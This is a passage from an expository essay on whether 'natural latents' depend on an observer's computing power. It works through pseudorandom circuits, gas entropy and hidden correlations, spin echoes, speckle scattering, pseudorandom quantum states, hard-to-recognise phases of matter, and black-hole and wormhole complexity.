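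But a function can meet this standard and still be useless as a cipher. One example is y = ax + b, with arithmetic modulo a large prime, where a and b are secret random numbers and a is not zero. The outputs for any two inputs look exactly like two different random numbers. But an observer who knows both inputs and their outputs can calculate a and b with school algebra, and then predict every other output. A cipher has to resist observers who see far more outputs than any fixed k.

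A random reversible circuit with n wires and only slightly more than n layers is conjectured to be, typically, a pseudorandom permutation. This means that no efficient observer who can ask for its outputs could tell it from a random shuffling of all the n-bit strings. An observer with unlimited time could, by working out whether the shuffling takes an even or odd number of swaps between two strings. A gate on three wires repeats the same swaps for every setting of the other wires, so a circuit with more than three wires always makes an even number of swaps, while a random shuffling needs an odd number half the time. Checking this directly for a circuit with 384 wires would require its outputs for all 2^384 inputs.

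If the conjecture is true, a secret random circuit contains a natural latent that bounded observers can't find. With n = 128, the circuit has about two million gates and takes some 60 million bits to describe, which is short only compared with a large amount of data. Suppose an observer sees two batches of 200,000 outputs each, all for known inputs. If different circuits behave like unrelated random shufflings, about 156,000 outputs are enough to determine what the circuit does. Either batch alone would then determine the circuit's behaviour, which would be the natural latent. Every gate is chosen at random, so nobody would have designed the circuit to be hard to analyse, but somebody would still have to keep it secret.

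### When the circuit is public

Someone who knows the circuit and sees its whole output can recover the input by undoing the gates in reverse order. Now suppose that everyone knows the circuit, but two observers each see the final values of only half the wires. Of the 384 wires, 128 start with random bits and the rest start at 0.

If the circuit acts like a random shuffling, either half of the output almost certainly determines the 128 starting bits. The chance that another starting state gives the same 192 values in that half is about 2^−64. The two halves are also independent once the starting bits are known, because nothing else is uncertain. The starting bits are therefore a natural latent under the original definition.

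Neither observer has an obvious way to find the starting bits other than trial and error. The conjecture about pseudorandom permutations doesn't guarantee that finding them is hard, because it assumes the circuit is secret. But if the two observers combine their halves, they can run the circuit backwards and recover the bits almost at once.

This creates a problem for the repaired definition, which requires a latent to be quick to compute from each part. If the search is infeasible, the starting bits fail that requirement. A constant also fails, because an efficient test can detect that the halves belong together by running the circuit backwards and checking for 256 zeros. Unless some other shared quantity is quick to compute from each half, the system has no efficient natural latent. A constant was enough for two blocks of F because putting the blocks together didn't help a bounded observer.

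The Alignment Research Center's post describes a similar search, for an input ending in n zeros that a known circuit maps to an output also ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros, and a random shuffling sends each to an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^−n. About 2ⁿ of them should therefore have such an output, and the chance that none does is only about e^(−2ⁿ).

Some circuits have no such input. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns any input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. The post conjectures that whenever a circuit has this very unlikely property, there is a fairly short explanation that a fast program can check, and that the program would accept no explanation for 99 per cent of random circuits. The inspiration is Gowers's principle that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. The conjecture could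 be true even if finding the explanation were infeasible, in which case the explanation would itself be hidden from bounded observers.

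## Gases, spin echoes and scattered light

Temperature is a natural latent only if distant chunks of a gas are independent given the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell attribute this independence to chaos. But even when its motion is chaotic, an isolated classical gas resembles a reversible circuit, because two different states of its molecules never lead to the same later state.

An exact description of N molecules takes 6N numbers, three for each molecule's position and three for its momentum. Suppose an observer knows only that these numbers lie in some region of the space of possible values. As the molecules move, the region stretches and folds, but by Liouville's theorem its volume stays the same. The gas's fine-grained entropy is the logarithm of that volume, so it never changes, whether or not the motion is chaotic.

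### One bit per molecule

Suppose one mole of gas fills the left half of an insulated box, and someone removes the partition. The gas spreads through the whole box and, if it is ideal, stays at the same temperature, but its thermodynamic entropy rises. *Entropy, Gravity, and an Apparent Violation of the Second Law* (2026) puts the increase at 5.763 joules per kelvin. One bit equals 9.57 × 10^−24 joules per kelvin, so the increase is about 6 × 10^23 bits, or one per molecule. Each bit specifies which half of the box a molecule is in, which is known before the expansion but not afterwards.

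The fine-grained entropy, which measures uncertainty about the whole, hasn't risen. The separate uncertainties about the parts now add up to 6 × 10^23 bits more than before, and correlations between the parts account for the increase. *The Physics of Information* likewise explains the spread of perfume from an open bottle as the observer losing track of correlations that still exist.

Two observers can therefore hold very different distributions for the same gas. One uses the thermal distribution, which depends only on the temperature and the size of the box. The other knows that the gas started on the left and calculates exactly what the laws of motion imply. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the second distribution from the first is the same 6 × 10^23 bits, compared with 1,920 bits for Alice's and Bob's views of F's two blocks. Temperature accounts for all the dependence in the first distribution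 but not in the second.

### Where the correlations are

*The correlation production in thermodynamics* (Li, 2018) shows that the location of the correlations depends on whether the molecules collide. Without collisions, the molecules stay independent of one another, and the missing bit lies in the relation between each molecule's position and its own velocity. In a box one metre long, 1,000 seconds after the start, a molecule at a given point can have come from the left half only if its velocity along the box lies in one of many narrow bands. The bands and the gaps between them are each a millimetre per second wide, so the gaps exclude half of all velocities. The bands get thinner with time but never merge.

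In *Entropy growth during free expansion of an ideal gas*, Chakraborti, Dhar and colleagues (2021) simulated ten million particles that move along a line and pass through one another. They sorted the particles into cells by position and velocity and calculated an entropy from the counts. The entropy rose towards its maximum, but halving the velocity width of the cells doubled the time this took, so an observer who measures velocity more precisely can detect the order for longer.

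In a follow-up, *Boltzmann's entropy during free expansion of an interacting ideal gas*, Chakraborti, Dhar and Kundu (2022) made the particles collide. They gave alternate particles different masses, because colliding particles of equal mass just swap velocities, which has the same effect as passing through each other. Beyond a certain point, finer cells no longer slowed the rise in entropy, because collisions had moved the order out of the individual particles.

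*Information in statistical physics* describes what happens next as a cascade. A collision correlates two molecules, each then hits others, and the order passes into correlations among three molecules, then four, and so on. At first the correlated molecules are close together, so most of the dependence lies within chunks or between neighbouring ones, but later it spreads through the box.

In *Bridging the gap between classical and quantum many-body information dynamics*, Pizzi, Malz and colleagues (2022) give a heuristic formula for the mutual information between two halves of an isolated chaotic system after a long time. It is roughly the system's thermal entropy minus its initial entropy, plus a small term for the boundary. They tested the formula on a chain of classical spins and found similar behaviour in a reversible version of rule 30. For the expanded gas, the formula gives 6 × 10^23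 bits of mutual information between the left and right halves. Chaos therefore creates dependence between distant parts of the gas, whereas there was none without collisions.

Smaller chunks behave differently. After the expansion, argon at room temperature and atmospheric pressure has an entropy of about 26.9 bits per atom, up from 25.9 before, counting states in the smallest units that quantum mechanics allows. If the motion has spread the possible states as evenly as a random shuffling would, any set of chunks with less than about 96 per cent of the gas looks perfectly thermal, even to an observer with unlimited computing time. Two chunks that each contain 45 per cent of the gas therefore share nothing but the temperature, and the correlations appear only when someone combines almost all of the gas.

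If this estimate is right, Wentworth and Lorell's claim holds for any two chunks of ordinary size, even under the exact distribution. But it fails for all the chunks considered jointly, which is how the mediation condition applies to them.

The correlations also fail the redundancy condition, which a seed meets. Each exact state of the left half is compatible with a vast number of states of the right half, and each of those with a vast number of other left-hand states. If an observer could read the same value of some quantity from either half, any two left-hand states compatible with the same right-hand state would have to give the same value. Chains of compatible states link practically all the states at a given temperature, so the quantity could not vary among them. Half the output of the public circuit was enough to determine its starting bits, but the unknown starting state of the gas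 takes 25.9 bits per atom, and half the gas has room for only 13.4.

For an observer who knows the exact distribution, the two halves have no good natural latent. They are still too dependent on each other after conditioning on temperature, and no other shared quantity accounts for the remaining dependence.

Pizzi and Yao (2024), in *Bipartite mutual information in classical many-body dynamics*, analyse a simpler system whose halves share information that an observer can read. Black particles move one way and white particles the other. When a black and a white particle meet, both disappear. Eventually only the colour that began in the majority survives, and looking at either half reveals which colour that is.

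They also point out that calculating the mutual information between two halves of a system takes resources that grow exponentially with the system's size. Their own exact calculations for cellular automata stopped at 36 cells. But that exponential growth applies to measuring the dependence in a whole distribution. An observer with perfect readings of every molecule in one particular gas could calculate the motion backwards and see whether the molecules all gathered on the left. For a mole of gas that would take an enormous amount of computing, but the work grows only in proportion to the number of collisions, so the observer is held back by missing readings rather than by a problem that is hard in the cryptographer's sense.

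### Chaos and measurement precision

Wentworth gave essentially this answer in a 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. His example is billiard balls on a table, where each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's direction. At that rate, an error of a nanometre grows to ten centimetres in about 27 collisions, so nobody can measure the balls precisely enough to predict their motion for long.

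Filan asked why anything in a deterministic world should be uncertain, since an observer who is part of that world could in principle carry a perfect record of the rest of it. Wentworth replied that many different states of the balls produce the same observation, even though no two of them produce the same future state. Filan then objected that if chaos makes the balls' final positions so sensitive to their initial ones, those final positions are an excellent measurement of the initial state, and asked why people don't measure it equally well.

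Wentworth answered in terms of how much information an observer can record. Suppose an observer reads the first ten binary digits of a chaotic system's state, and with each step those digits come to depend on one more digit of the initial state. After 90 steps, they depend on 100 initial digits, too many for ten digits to record. Likewise, a person has far too few atoms to record the states of all the other atoms in the universe, unless those states have some extremely simple structure.

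Filan suggested that they might, since physicists think the universe began in a state of low entropy, which should be easy to encode. Wentworth was not aware of this, and they moved on. A partial reply is that a low-entropy state is easier to describe than a thermal one but needn't have a short description. Specifying the exact state of argon confined to half the box still takes 25.9 bits per atom, compared with 26.9 when it fills the box. If the universe began in a state that a short program could print, and its laws were deterministic, Filan's objection would be much stronger.

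The argon estimate also supports Wentworth's appeal to precision. Only one of the 26.9 bits per atom distinguishes the expanded gas from an ordinary thermal one. An instrument that misses slightly more than one bit per atom therefore gives readings that look thermal, and no amount of computing can find the order in them. Real instruments miss nearly all the bits. If we treat the readings, rather than the exact states, as the parts of the system, temperature meets the original conditions for a natural latent without any limit on computing time.

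This defence works for the gas but not for a pseudorandom seed, because a block of F still determines the seed after noise has flipped a tenth of the block's bits.

### Disturbance from outside

A defender could also point out that no real gas is isolated. Suppose someone a kilometre away moves a one-kilogram book by a metre. The change in its gravity shifts two neighbouring gas molecules relative to each other by about 5 × 10^−49 metres between one collision and the next. If each collision doubles that shift, it reaches the size of a molecule after about 130 collisions, which take about 20 billionths of a second in ordinary air. Anyone calculating the motion backwards from then on would need to account for the book, as well as the walls of the box, which disturb the gas far more.

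On this view, the surroundings carry the correlations away, and the gas really becomes thermal. Li shows that this is consistent with exact dynamics. Under reasonable approximations, the entropy created when a system exchanges heat with its surroundings equals the growth in mutual information between the two. Their joint entropy stays constant, but the gas alone no longer contains a record of its initial state.

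Chakraborti and colleagues quote a verdict that explanations of irreversibility from chaos or imperfect isolation are "either unnecessary, misguided or misleading". Their own simulated gas spreads irreversibly with neither chaos nor outside disturbance. But they are explaining why a gas visibly fills its box. Outside disturbance does affect whether the gas's chunks are exactly independent, which is a separate question.

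Moderate disturbance may not remove all dependence between distant parts. Pizzi and colleagues measured randomly chosen cells of their reversible automaton at each step, using a faulty device that sometimes flipped the cell. The dependence between the automaton's two halves still grew with the size of the system as long as the device measured fewer than about half the cells at each step. Chaotic motion keeps creating correlations while the disturbance removes them. But the surviving correlations may come largely from the new flips, so they needn't preserve any record of the starting state.

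### Spin echoes

Some experiments recover order that seems to have vanished. Many atomic nuclei have spin and behave like tiny magnets. In a strong magnetic field, the direction of each spin rotates steadily around the field. In 1950 Erwin Hahn discovered an echo in the signal from such spins. *Information in statistical physics* explains the experiment for a liquid, where the spins hardly affect one another.

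1. The spins start out aligned with the field. A short radio pulse tips them by 90 degrees, so that they all point the same way at right angles to it and together produce a magnetisation that a coil can detect.
2. The field is slightly uneven, so the spins turn at slightly different speeds. They fan out until they point in all directions, and the total magnetisation falls to zero.
3. After a time τ, a second pulse turns every spin by 180 degrees about an axis at right angles to the field. A spin that was 72 degrees ahead of the average is now 72 degrees behind.
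4. Each spin continues at its own speed, so the fast ones catch up and the slow ones fall back. At time 2τ they all point the same way again, and the magnetisation returns.

The hidden order is a correlation between each spin's direction and the strength of the field at its location. For spins with two possible states, all aligned at the start, the entropy calculated from the magnetisation rises by one bit per spin, the same amount per particle as in the expanding gas, and then falls back to zero. The recovery isn't perfect, and the echoes from repeated pulses gradually shrink, because the spins also interact with one another and with the rest of the material.

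A small change to the experiment would produce a hidden natural latent. Suppose the experimenter tips the spins towards a randomly chosen direction. Once the spins have fanned out, neither half of the liquid has any magnetisation, but either half alone would give an echo that reveals the direction. If the field and the elapsed time are known, the halves share no other uncertainty, so the direction satisfies both conditions for a natural latent. An observer who can apply the second pulse finds the direction in a fraction of a second, but one who can only measure magnetisation will never find it, because they lack the control needed to produce the echo.

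Each of Hahn's spins retains information about its own past, like a molecule that never collides. In a solid, neighbouring spins interact strongly, and the order spreads into correlations among more and more of them, as it does in a gas with collisions. In 1971 Rhim, Pines and Waugh reversed that process too. Their paper *Spin Echoes and Loschmidt's Paradox* describes the pulse sequence, which they call a magic sandwich.

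In a strong field along the z axis, the interaction between two spins I and J is proportional to

I·J − 3·I_z·J_z.

A strong radio signal makes the spins turn rapidly about the x axis, which replaces the z expression with the average of the z expression and the matching y expression. The x, y and z expressions add up to zero, so that average is minus one half of the x expression. A 90-degree pulse before the radio signal and an opposite pulse after it turn x back into z. While the signal lasts, the spins therefore evolve backwards at half speed, and a burst of 200 microseconds undoes 100 microseconds of ordinary evolution. The reversal is approximate because this calculation leaves out smaller terms in the interaction, which matter less when the radio signal is stronger. Tomaselli, Hediger and colleagues (1996), in *Nuclear magnetic resonance polarization and coherence echoes in static and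 rotating solids*, later studied how order spreads and refocuses in such networks of spins.

Waugh and colleagues compare the experimenter to a demon they name after Josef Loschmidt, who objected in the 1870s that a gas would return to its earlier state if every molecule's velocity were reversed. The demon uses only large-scale manipulations and must know the forces at work, but not the state of the particles. The paper credits Hahn with a method for reversing electrons that move in a plane. A strong magnetic field bends each electron's path through three quarters of a circle, and the opposite field then bends it a quarter circle the other way, so that every electron retraces its earlier path. Waugh and colleagues left open whether all isolated systems allow something similar.

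The demon doesn't have to find the correlations or calculate anything, because the particles' own motion undoes the scrambling. Someone who has only the finished blocks, and not the seed, has no such shortcut.

Physicists and philosophers have argued about what the echo implies for entropy. Blatt in 1959, and Ridderbos and Redhead in 1998, used it against coarse-graining, which calculates entropy from a deliberately blurred description (*The Five Problems of Irreversibility* (2020) sets out their argument). They argued that the blurred entropy has already reached its maximum when the second pulse arrives, which makes the echo seem inexplicable. Ridderbos and Redhead preferred to explain true equilibrium by outside disturbance. According to *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008), Lavis replied that the maximum is an artefact of how they calculated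 it. *The spin-echo system reconsidered* adds that whether the echo violates the second law of thermodynamics depends on whether the law is strict or statistical. *Consistent thermodynamics for spin echoes* (2010) includes the correlations between spins and their positions in the large-scale description, and entropy defined this way never falls.

Whichever definition is best, zero magnetisation is a poor summary of a sample for anyone who can apply the second pulse. The pulse produces an echo if the spins have fanned out but not if they are truly random, although the magnetisation is zero beforehand in both cases.

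### Light through a scattering layer

Laser light that passes through a layer of white paint forms speckle, a grainy pattern of bright and dark spots. The light at each spot is the sum of waves that took many different paths through the layer, and any image it carried seems to be lost. But ordinary scattering is linear, so doubling an incoming wave doubles its contribution, and the contributions of separate waves add up. If Eₙ is the incoming wave at point n, the outgoing wave at point m is

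E′ₘ = Σₙ tₘₙ Eₙ,

where the numbers tₘₙ form the layer's transmission matrix.

In 2010 Popoff and colleagues measured part of such a matrix for an opaque layer, using 256 controllable segments of the incoming beam and 256 points on a camera. They sent in known patterns and recorded the outgoing waves by interfering them with a reference wave. With the matrix, they could focus light through the layer and recover images from the speckle. Undoing the scattering means solving 256 linear equations, which takes about six million multiplications. Measuring only brightness also gives enough information, because the brightness at each point depends on at most 256² = 65,536 unknown numbers, which can be determined with enough test patterns. Cipher designers avoid linear functions because anyone with enough known inputs and outputs can work out the function and undo it.

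Sometimes an observer doesn't need to measure the layer, because tilting the incoming beam slightly shifts the speckle pattern by the same angle and otherwise hardly changes it. Physicists call this the memory effect. It holds over an angle of roughly λ/2πL, where λ is the wavelength and L is the thickness of the layer. For green light and a layer a hundredth of a millimetre thick, that is about half a degree.

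A small glowing object behind the layer therefore produces many shifted copies of one speckle pattern, one for each point of the object. An image's autocorrelation measures how closely it matches shifted copies of itself. The autocorrelation of a single speckle pattern has one sharp peak, so the autocorrelation of the camera image is close to that of the object, plus a constant background. A standard algorithm can then reconstruct the object's shape. Bertolotti and colleagues demonstrated this approach in 2012 by scanning a laser beam across the layer, and Katz and colleagues did so in 2014 with a single camera image. Either half of a large enough speckle image gives nearly the same autocorrelation, so the shape is an approximate natural latent over the two halves, and a bounded observer can find it.

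Pappu and colleagues proposed using speckle for security in *Physical One-Way Functions* (2002). They made a token by embedding tiny glass spheres in clear epoxy, then shone a laser through it and converted the speckle into a string of bits. Each angle and position of the beam gives a different string. A bank could record many of these strings before issuing the token, then later ask for one of them to check that the token is genuine. It would be extremely difficult to make a second token with its spheres in the same places, or to work out from the speckle where the spheres are.

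However, linearity limits how much of a token's behaviour stays secret from someone who has held it. A face of one square centimetre admits only about a billion independent patterns of red light. At a thousand measurements a second, an attacker could measure the response to each pattern in about 12 days and then calculate the response to any beam, without learning where the spheres are.

The positions of the spheres could still be a hidden natural latent over two speckle images of the same token. Each image would need to contain more information than it takes to specify the positions, which is plausible for a few hundred spheres but not for the countless grains in a layer of paint. The observer would also have to be unable to recover the positions. Nobody has proved that recovering them is infeasible, and the cryptographic definition of a one-way function doesn't apply to a single token of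 fixed size.

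## Quantum matter and black holes

In most of the physical systems considered so far, observers missed the structure because they lacked precision or control. With quantum matter, an observer can have a perfect quantum computer and as many samples as it can process, and still miss the structure because it doesn't have enough computing time.

A qubit is a quantum system with two basic states, 0 and 1, such as the spin of an electron. The state of n qubits gives a complex number, or amplitude, to each of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit strings. Measuring all the qubits yields each string with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude. In the two-qubit state

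(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2,

each qubit by itself behaves like a fair coin flip, although the pair is in a completely definite state. The qubits are entangled. Their entanglement entropy, which measures how uncertain each one is on its own, is one bit.

### Pseudorandom quantum states

Preparing a state drawn uniformly at random from all possible states of n qubits usually takes time exponential in n. In *Pseudorandom States, Non-Cloning Theorems and Quantum Money* (2017), Ji, Liu and Song defined pseudorandom states as a substitute. Each key gives a state that a quantum computer can prepare quickly, and no efficient quantum algorithm can distinguish many copies of it from many copies of a random state.

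The definition of a pseudorandom state has to allow the observer many copies. Suppose someone stores n coin flips in n qubits. One copy is indistinguishable from one copy of a random state, but an observer with two copies can measure both and see the same string twice. Under this definition, as *Practical Tests and Witnesses of Fermionic non-Gaussianity* (2026) explains, pseudorandom states have to match random ones on every property that an efficient experiment can estimate from any polynomial number of copies.

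Bouland, Fefferman and Vazirani (2019), in *Computational pseudorandomness, the wormhole growth paradox, and constraints on the AdS/CFT duality*, explain how Ji, Liu and Song constructed pseudorandom quantum states. Every n-bit string gets an amplitude of the same size, and a pseudorandom function fₖ with key k decides whether its sign is plus or minus. If coin flips chose the signs instead, even an observer with unlimited computing time could not tell a polynomial number of copies from copies of a random state. But most of the 2^(2ⁿ) possible sign patterns would take exponentially long to prepare. With a short-keyed pseudorandom function, the state can be prepared quickly, and bounded observers can't detect the substitution if the function is secure against quantum computers.

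The key is a natural latent over two batches of copies, because the batches are independent once the key is known and either batch determines it. With 100 qubits and a 128-bit key, each batch needs two copies. One copy can't determine the key, because 100 qubits yield at most 100 bits. But the states for different keys barely overlap, so an observer with unlimited computing time could identify the key from two copies with an error of about 2^−70. *Entanglement theory with limited computational resources* (2025) notes that states a quantum computer can prepare efficiently can never look random to an unlimited observer with enough copies.

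### Pseudoentanglement

A random state is almost as entangled as possible. If 1,000 qubits are in a random state, the entanglement entropy between any two halves is about 499 bits. *Quantum Pseudoentanglement* (Aaronson, Bouland and colleagues, 2022) constructs states with very little entanglement that no efficient observer can distinguish from random ones.

Their construction changes one step of Ji, Liu and Song's by giving a nonzero amplitude only to a pseudorandom subset of the strings. To prepare the state, a quantum computer puts a few of its qubits into an equal superposition of all their values and leaves the others at 0. It then applies a pseudorandom permutation to scatter the resulting strings, and sets the signs of their amplitudes.

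Suppose the subset contains 2^100 of the 2^1000 strings. Then the entanglement entropy is at most 100 bits for any division of the qubits into two groups. If the subset and signs were truly random, t copies of the state would differ from t copies of a random state by at most a constant times t²/2^100, which is about 2^−60 for a million copies.

The entanglement can't be much lower, because an experiment called the swap test would reveal it. The observer takes two copies of the state and compares half the qubits of one with the same half of the other. If the entanglement entropy is E bits, the test passes with a probability at least 2^−(E+1) above one half. About ten million pairs of copies would reveal this excess at ten bits of entanglement, but no feasible number would at 100 bits. The entropy of a pseudorandom state therefore has to grow faster than log n, and Aaronson and colleagues'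 construction works for any such growth rate. It requires only a one-way function that quantum computers can't invert.

An efficient observer with copies of an unknown state therefore can't in general estimate its entanglement entropy, even well enough to tell slightly more than log n bits from an amount proportional to n. The gap is wider for mixed states, which include ordinary uncertainty about which state was prepared. *Pseudorandom density matrices* (2024) finds that a mixed state with no entanglement can look to such an observer like one with an amount proportional to n. Someone who has the key can work out the actual amount from the way the state was made.

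### Very shallow circuits

A pseudorandom unitary is an operation on qubits, carried out by an efficient quantum circuit that a key selects. No efficient experiment can distinguish the circuit from a random operation, even if the experimenter chooses the inputs. Schuster, Haferkamp and Huang showed in *Random unitaries in extremely low depth* (2024) that such circuits need surprisingly few layers.

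The construction divides a line of qubits into short patches. One layer of small random operations acts on neighbouring pairs of patches, and a second layer acts on pairs shifted by one patch, like courses of bricks. For 1,000 qubits, patches of 50 are enough to fool anyone who applies the circuit at most 1,000 times. Even if the observer has unlimited computing time, the results differ from those of a truly random operation by about two parts in a million. To fool every efficient observer, however many times they apply the circuit, the small operations must be pseudorandom. The number of layers then grows only as a power of log n, where n is the number of qubits.

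A classical circuit on a line could not do this. Flipping one input bit affects only the bits a signal can reach, so a circuit with fewer than n/4 layers leaves at least three quarters of the output unchanged. The random reversible circuits described earlier were not limited in this way because they had many layers and could connect distant wires. In the quantum circuit with patches of 50, a disturbance also reaches at most 200 of the 1,000 qubits. But quantum measurements can be incompatible, and the small operations hide information in local properties that are almost always incompatible with whatever the observer measures.

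An observer who could run the circuit backwards, as in a spin-echo experiment, could easily detect its structure. They would run it forwards, disturb one qubit, run it backwards, and find most qubits unchanged. Without the ability to run it backwards, an efficient observer can't measure how far influence spreads through the circuit or how much entanglement it creates.

The pseudorandom version assumes that no quantum algorithm can solve learning with errors, or LWE, in less than roughly exponential time. LWE resembles learning parity with noise, but its equations use arithmetic modulo a larger number. The AI-found quantum algorithm for structured lattice problems is a reason for less confidence in this assumption, but it doesn't refute it, because LWE in general lacks that structure.

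### Phases of matter

Whether a material is magnetic is a standard example of a large-scale fact that doesn't depend on the observer. Physicists classify materials into phases, and two quantum states are in the same phase if a shallow circuit of local operations can turn one into the other. If the phase involves a symmetry, such as exchanging up and down for every spin, the circuit must respect that symmetry. In *Hardness of recognizing phases of matter*, Schuster, Kufel and colleagues (2025) proved, under the same LWE assumption, that recognising a phase can be infeasible.

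They apply a secret, shallow pseudorandom circuit to a simple example of each phase. The circuit respects the symmetry and is too shallow to change the phase, but every result looks like a random symmetric state. Efficient observers therefore can't distinguish the results from one another either. The proof covers these four cases:

| Phase | Simple example | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | unentangled qubits | no long-range order |
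| Symmetry-breaking | an equal combination of all 0s and all 1s | distant qubits always agree |
| Symmetry-protected | cluster state | correlations along a string of qubits |
| Topological | toric code | patterns around closed loops, and a characteristic amount of entanglement |

All these features survive the circuit, and anyone who knows the circuit can check them. For everyone else, the time needed to recognise the phase grows exponentially with the correlation range, which is the greatest distance at which parts of the material are correlated. If that range grows faster than log n, the time exceeds every polynomial in n. This lower bound can't be raised much, because some general methods can recognise the phase by reconstructing the state, in time that is also exponential in the correlation range.

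Schuster and colleagues found the same difficulty in a classical magnet. Its bits start either all 0 or all 1, with equal probability. They add one coin flip for each bit, divide everything into patches, and scramble each patch with its own secret pseudorandom permutation. Efficient observers can't distinguish samples of the result from coin flips, so they can't tell that the magnet has a direction.

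The direction is still a natural latent under the original definition. Suppose a patch contains 100 of the magnet's bits and 100 coin flips, and a 128-bit key selects its permutation. Unscrambling the patch with a wrong key gives 100 matching bits with probability 2^−99. For two samples of the patch, the expected number of wrong keys that pass this test in both is 2^128 × 2^−198 = 2^−70. An observer with unlimited computing time can therefore find the key from a single patch and read the magnet's direction in each sample. Every patch gives the same directions, and the patches are independent once the directions are known.

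A compass near any small piece of an ordinary magnet reveals the magnet's direction. The scrambled magnet stores its direction just as redundantly, but a bounded observer without the keys finds only a constant. So even a familiar physical summary, such as a magnet's direction, can be available to some observers and not to others who have exactly the same data.

These examples are designed, though, and Schuster and colleagues stress that liquids, solids and ordinary magnets are easy to recognise. The forces that would make these designed states ground states (states of lowest energy) act on many qubits at once, and the number of qubits grows with the correlation range. Forces in nature usually involve only a few particles. Nobody knows whether few-particle forces can produce phases this hard to recognise. Arguments from conformal field theory suggest that many can't. Near a phase transition,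 a magnet's average magnetisation should shrink only as a power of the correlation length, which leaves a signal that a feasible number of measurements can detect.

The proofs also cover only discrete symmetries, such as exchanging up and down. A continuous symmetry usually comes with a conserved quantity, such as electric charge. A shallow circuit can't spread that quantity across the material quickly enough to look random.

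### Decoding a black hole's radiation

Black holes slowly evaporate by giving off Hawking radiation. In 2012 Almheiri, Marolf, Polchinski and Sully argued that three common beliefs about this process conflict. If evaporation destroys no information, then radiation now leaving an old black hole must be entangled with radiation that left long ago. If an infalling observer notices nothing special at the horizon, the same outgoing radiation must also be entangled with something just inside. But a qubit can't be fully entangled with two separate systems. To resolve the conflict, they proposed a "firewall" of high-energy particles at the horizon.

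In the thought experiment behind the argument, Alice collects the early radiation, extracts the qubit that is entangled with the outgoing one, and then jumps into the black hole to look for the outgoing qubit's other partner. Harlow and Hayden (2013), in *Quantum Computation vs. Firewalls*, argued that she would never finish the extraction. A black hole of mass M, in natural units, has about n = M² bits of entropy and evaporates in a time proportional to M³, or n^(3/2). They conjectured that the extraction takes time exponential in the entropy of the remaining black hole. For a black hole with the Sun's mass, *The Complexity of Quantum States and Transformations* (2016) gives 10^67 years for the evaporation and roughly 2^(10^67) years for the extraction.

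Alice needs much longer to recover the information than the black hole took to scramble it, because she has the early radiation but not the rest of the black hole and so cannot simply run the scrambling backwards. The same was true of the public reversible circuit, which an observer could run backwards with the whole output but not with half of it.

Harlow and Hayden supported their conjecture with a theorem. If a fast method could extract the entangled qubit whenever extraction is possible, for every efficient circuit that might stand in for the black hole, then quantum computers could solve every problem in a class called QSZK. These are problems where an all-powerful but untrusted helper can convince a quantum computer that the answer is yes while revealing essentially nothing else. Few experts expect quantum computers to solve them all without the helper. *Black-Hole Radiation Decoding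 is Quantum Cryptography* (2022) proves that this extraction is hard for some circuits if and only if quantum bit commitments exist, which are cryptographic protocols that let someone fix a choice now and reveal it later.

But these theorems concern the hardest circuits, and a real black hole follows one particular law of motion. Harlow and Hayden say they can't prove its radiation is hard to decode.

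They also proposed that a theory needn't treat two quantities as separate if no single observer has enough time and memory to measure both. The qubit inside the horizon and the one hidden in the distant radiation could then be the same qubit described twice. Susskind (2013), in *Black Hole Complementarity and the Harlow-Hayden Conjecture*, describes the interior information as redundant with information in the radiation. On this proposal, a limit on computing affects which facts exist, whereas for a pseudorandom seed it affects only who can find the seed.

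### The volume of a wormhole

According to the AdS/CFT correspondence, which is still a conjecture, a theory of gravity in a negatively curved space is exactly equivalent to a quantum theory without gravity on that space's boundary. Physicists call the translation between the two a dictionary. In the gravity theory, certain pairs of black holes are joined by a wormhole whose volume grows for an exponentially long time. In the boundary theory, the results of ordinary measurements soon stop changing, so it isn't obvious what corresponds to the growing volume. Susskind proposed that the volume corresponds to the number of steps a quantum computer needs to prepare the boundary state.

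Bouland and colleagues argued that no efficient observer could read the volume from the boundary, whatever it corresponds to there. They interrupt the boundary system's evolution with small "shocks", because anyone who knew the law of motion could run an undisturbed evolution backwards and time it, which would reveal the volume. Each shock applies one of four operations, chosen at random, to a single qubit (one of the four does nothing). Sixty-four shocks allow 4^64 = 2^128 patterns, and the pattern serves as the secret key.

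They conjecture that recognising such states takes time exponential in the number of shocks. They prove this for a simplified system in which a random permutation of bit strings replaces the evolution and the observer can only run that permutation forwards or backwards. They also sketch a proof for the quantum version under the same restriction. Real boundary dynamics have more structure than these simplified models, and energy measurements on a great many copies would reveal information about the shocks, so the conjecture limits the number of copies the observer has.

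If the conjecture holds, no efficient observer on the boundary can distinguish a set of boundary states whose wormholes have volumes proportional to n² from a set whose wormholes have volumes proportional to n³. On the gravity side, the volume is a coarse feature of the geometry. No single traveller could measure it, but someone who simulated several travellers inside the wormhole could estimate it by combining their observations. If the dictionary were quick to apply and a quantum computer could efficiently simulate gravity, a boundary observer could use this method to distinguish the two sets efficiently. So if the conjecture holds, at least one of those two assumptions is false.

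If the dictionary is hard to compute, the two theories describe one world and a function translates between them, but no bounded observer can use it on the wormhole's interior. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem leaves open the same gap between what a description determines and what an observer can work out from it. Here, even a summary as simple as a volume becomes infeasible to translate. *Spoofing Entanglement in Holography* (2024) extends the idea to pseudoentanglement and offers candidate states within such theories for which efficient observers would misjudge the entanglement.

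### Horizons from pseudorandomness

In *Cryptographic Censorship*, Engelhardt, Folkestad and colleagues (2024) reason in the opposite direction, from hidden structure to geometry. They show that if the boundary theory's evolution is close enough to a typical pseudorandom unitary, the corresponding space must contain an event horizon, which is the edge of the region from which signals can reach a distant observer.

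1. A boundary observer can learn everything in the region that signals can reach and return from. They could send rockets to take measurements and wait for them to come back, so this shouldn't take exponential effort.
2. No efficient algorithm can learn a typical pseudorandom evolution. For nearly all such evolutions and starting states, the algorithm's predicted state differs from the true one, on average, by at least a fixed amount, so it gets some measurable quantity wrong.
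3. The observer's algorithm is right about everything within reach, so the quantity it gets wrong must lie beyond reach. The accessible region therefore has an edge, which is an event horizon.

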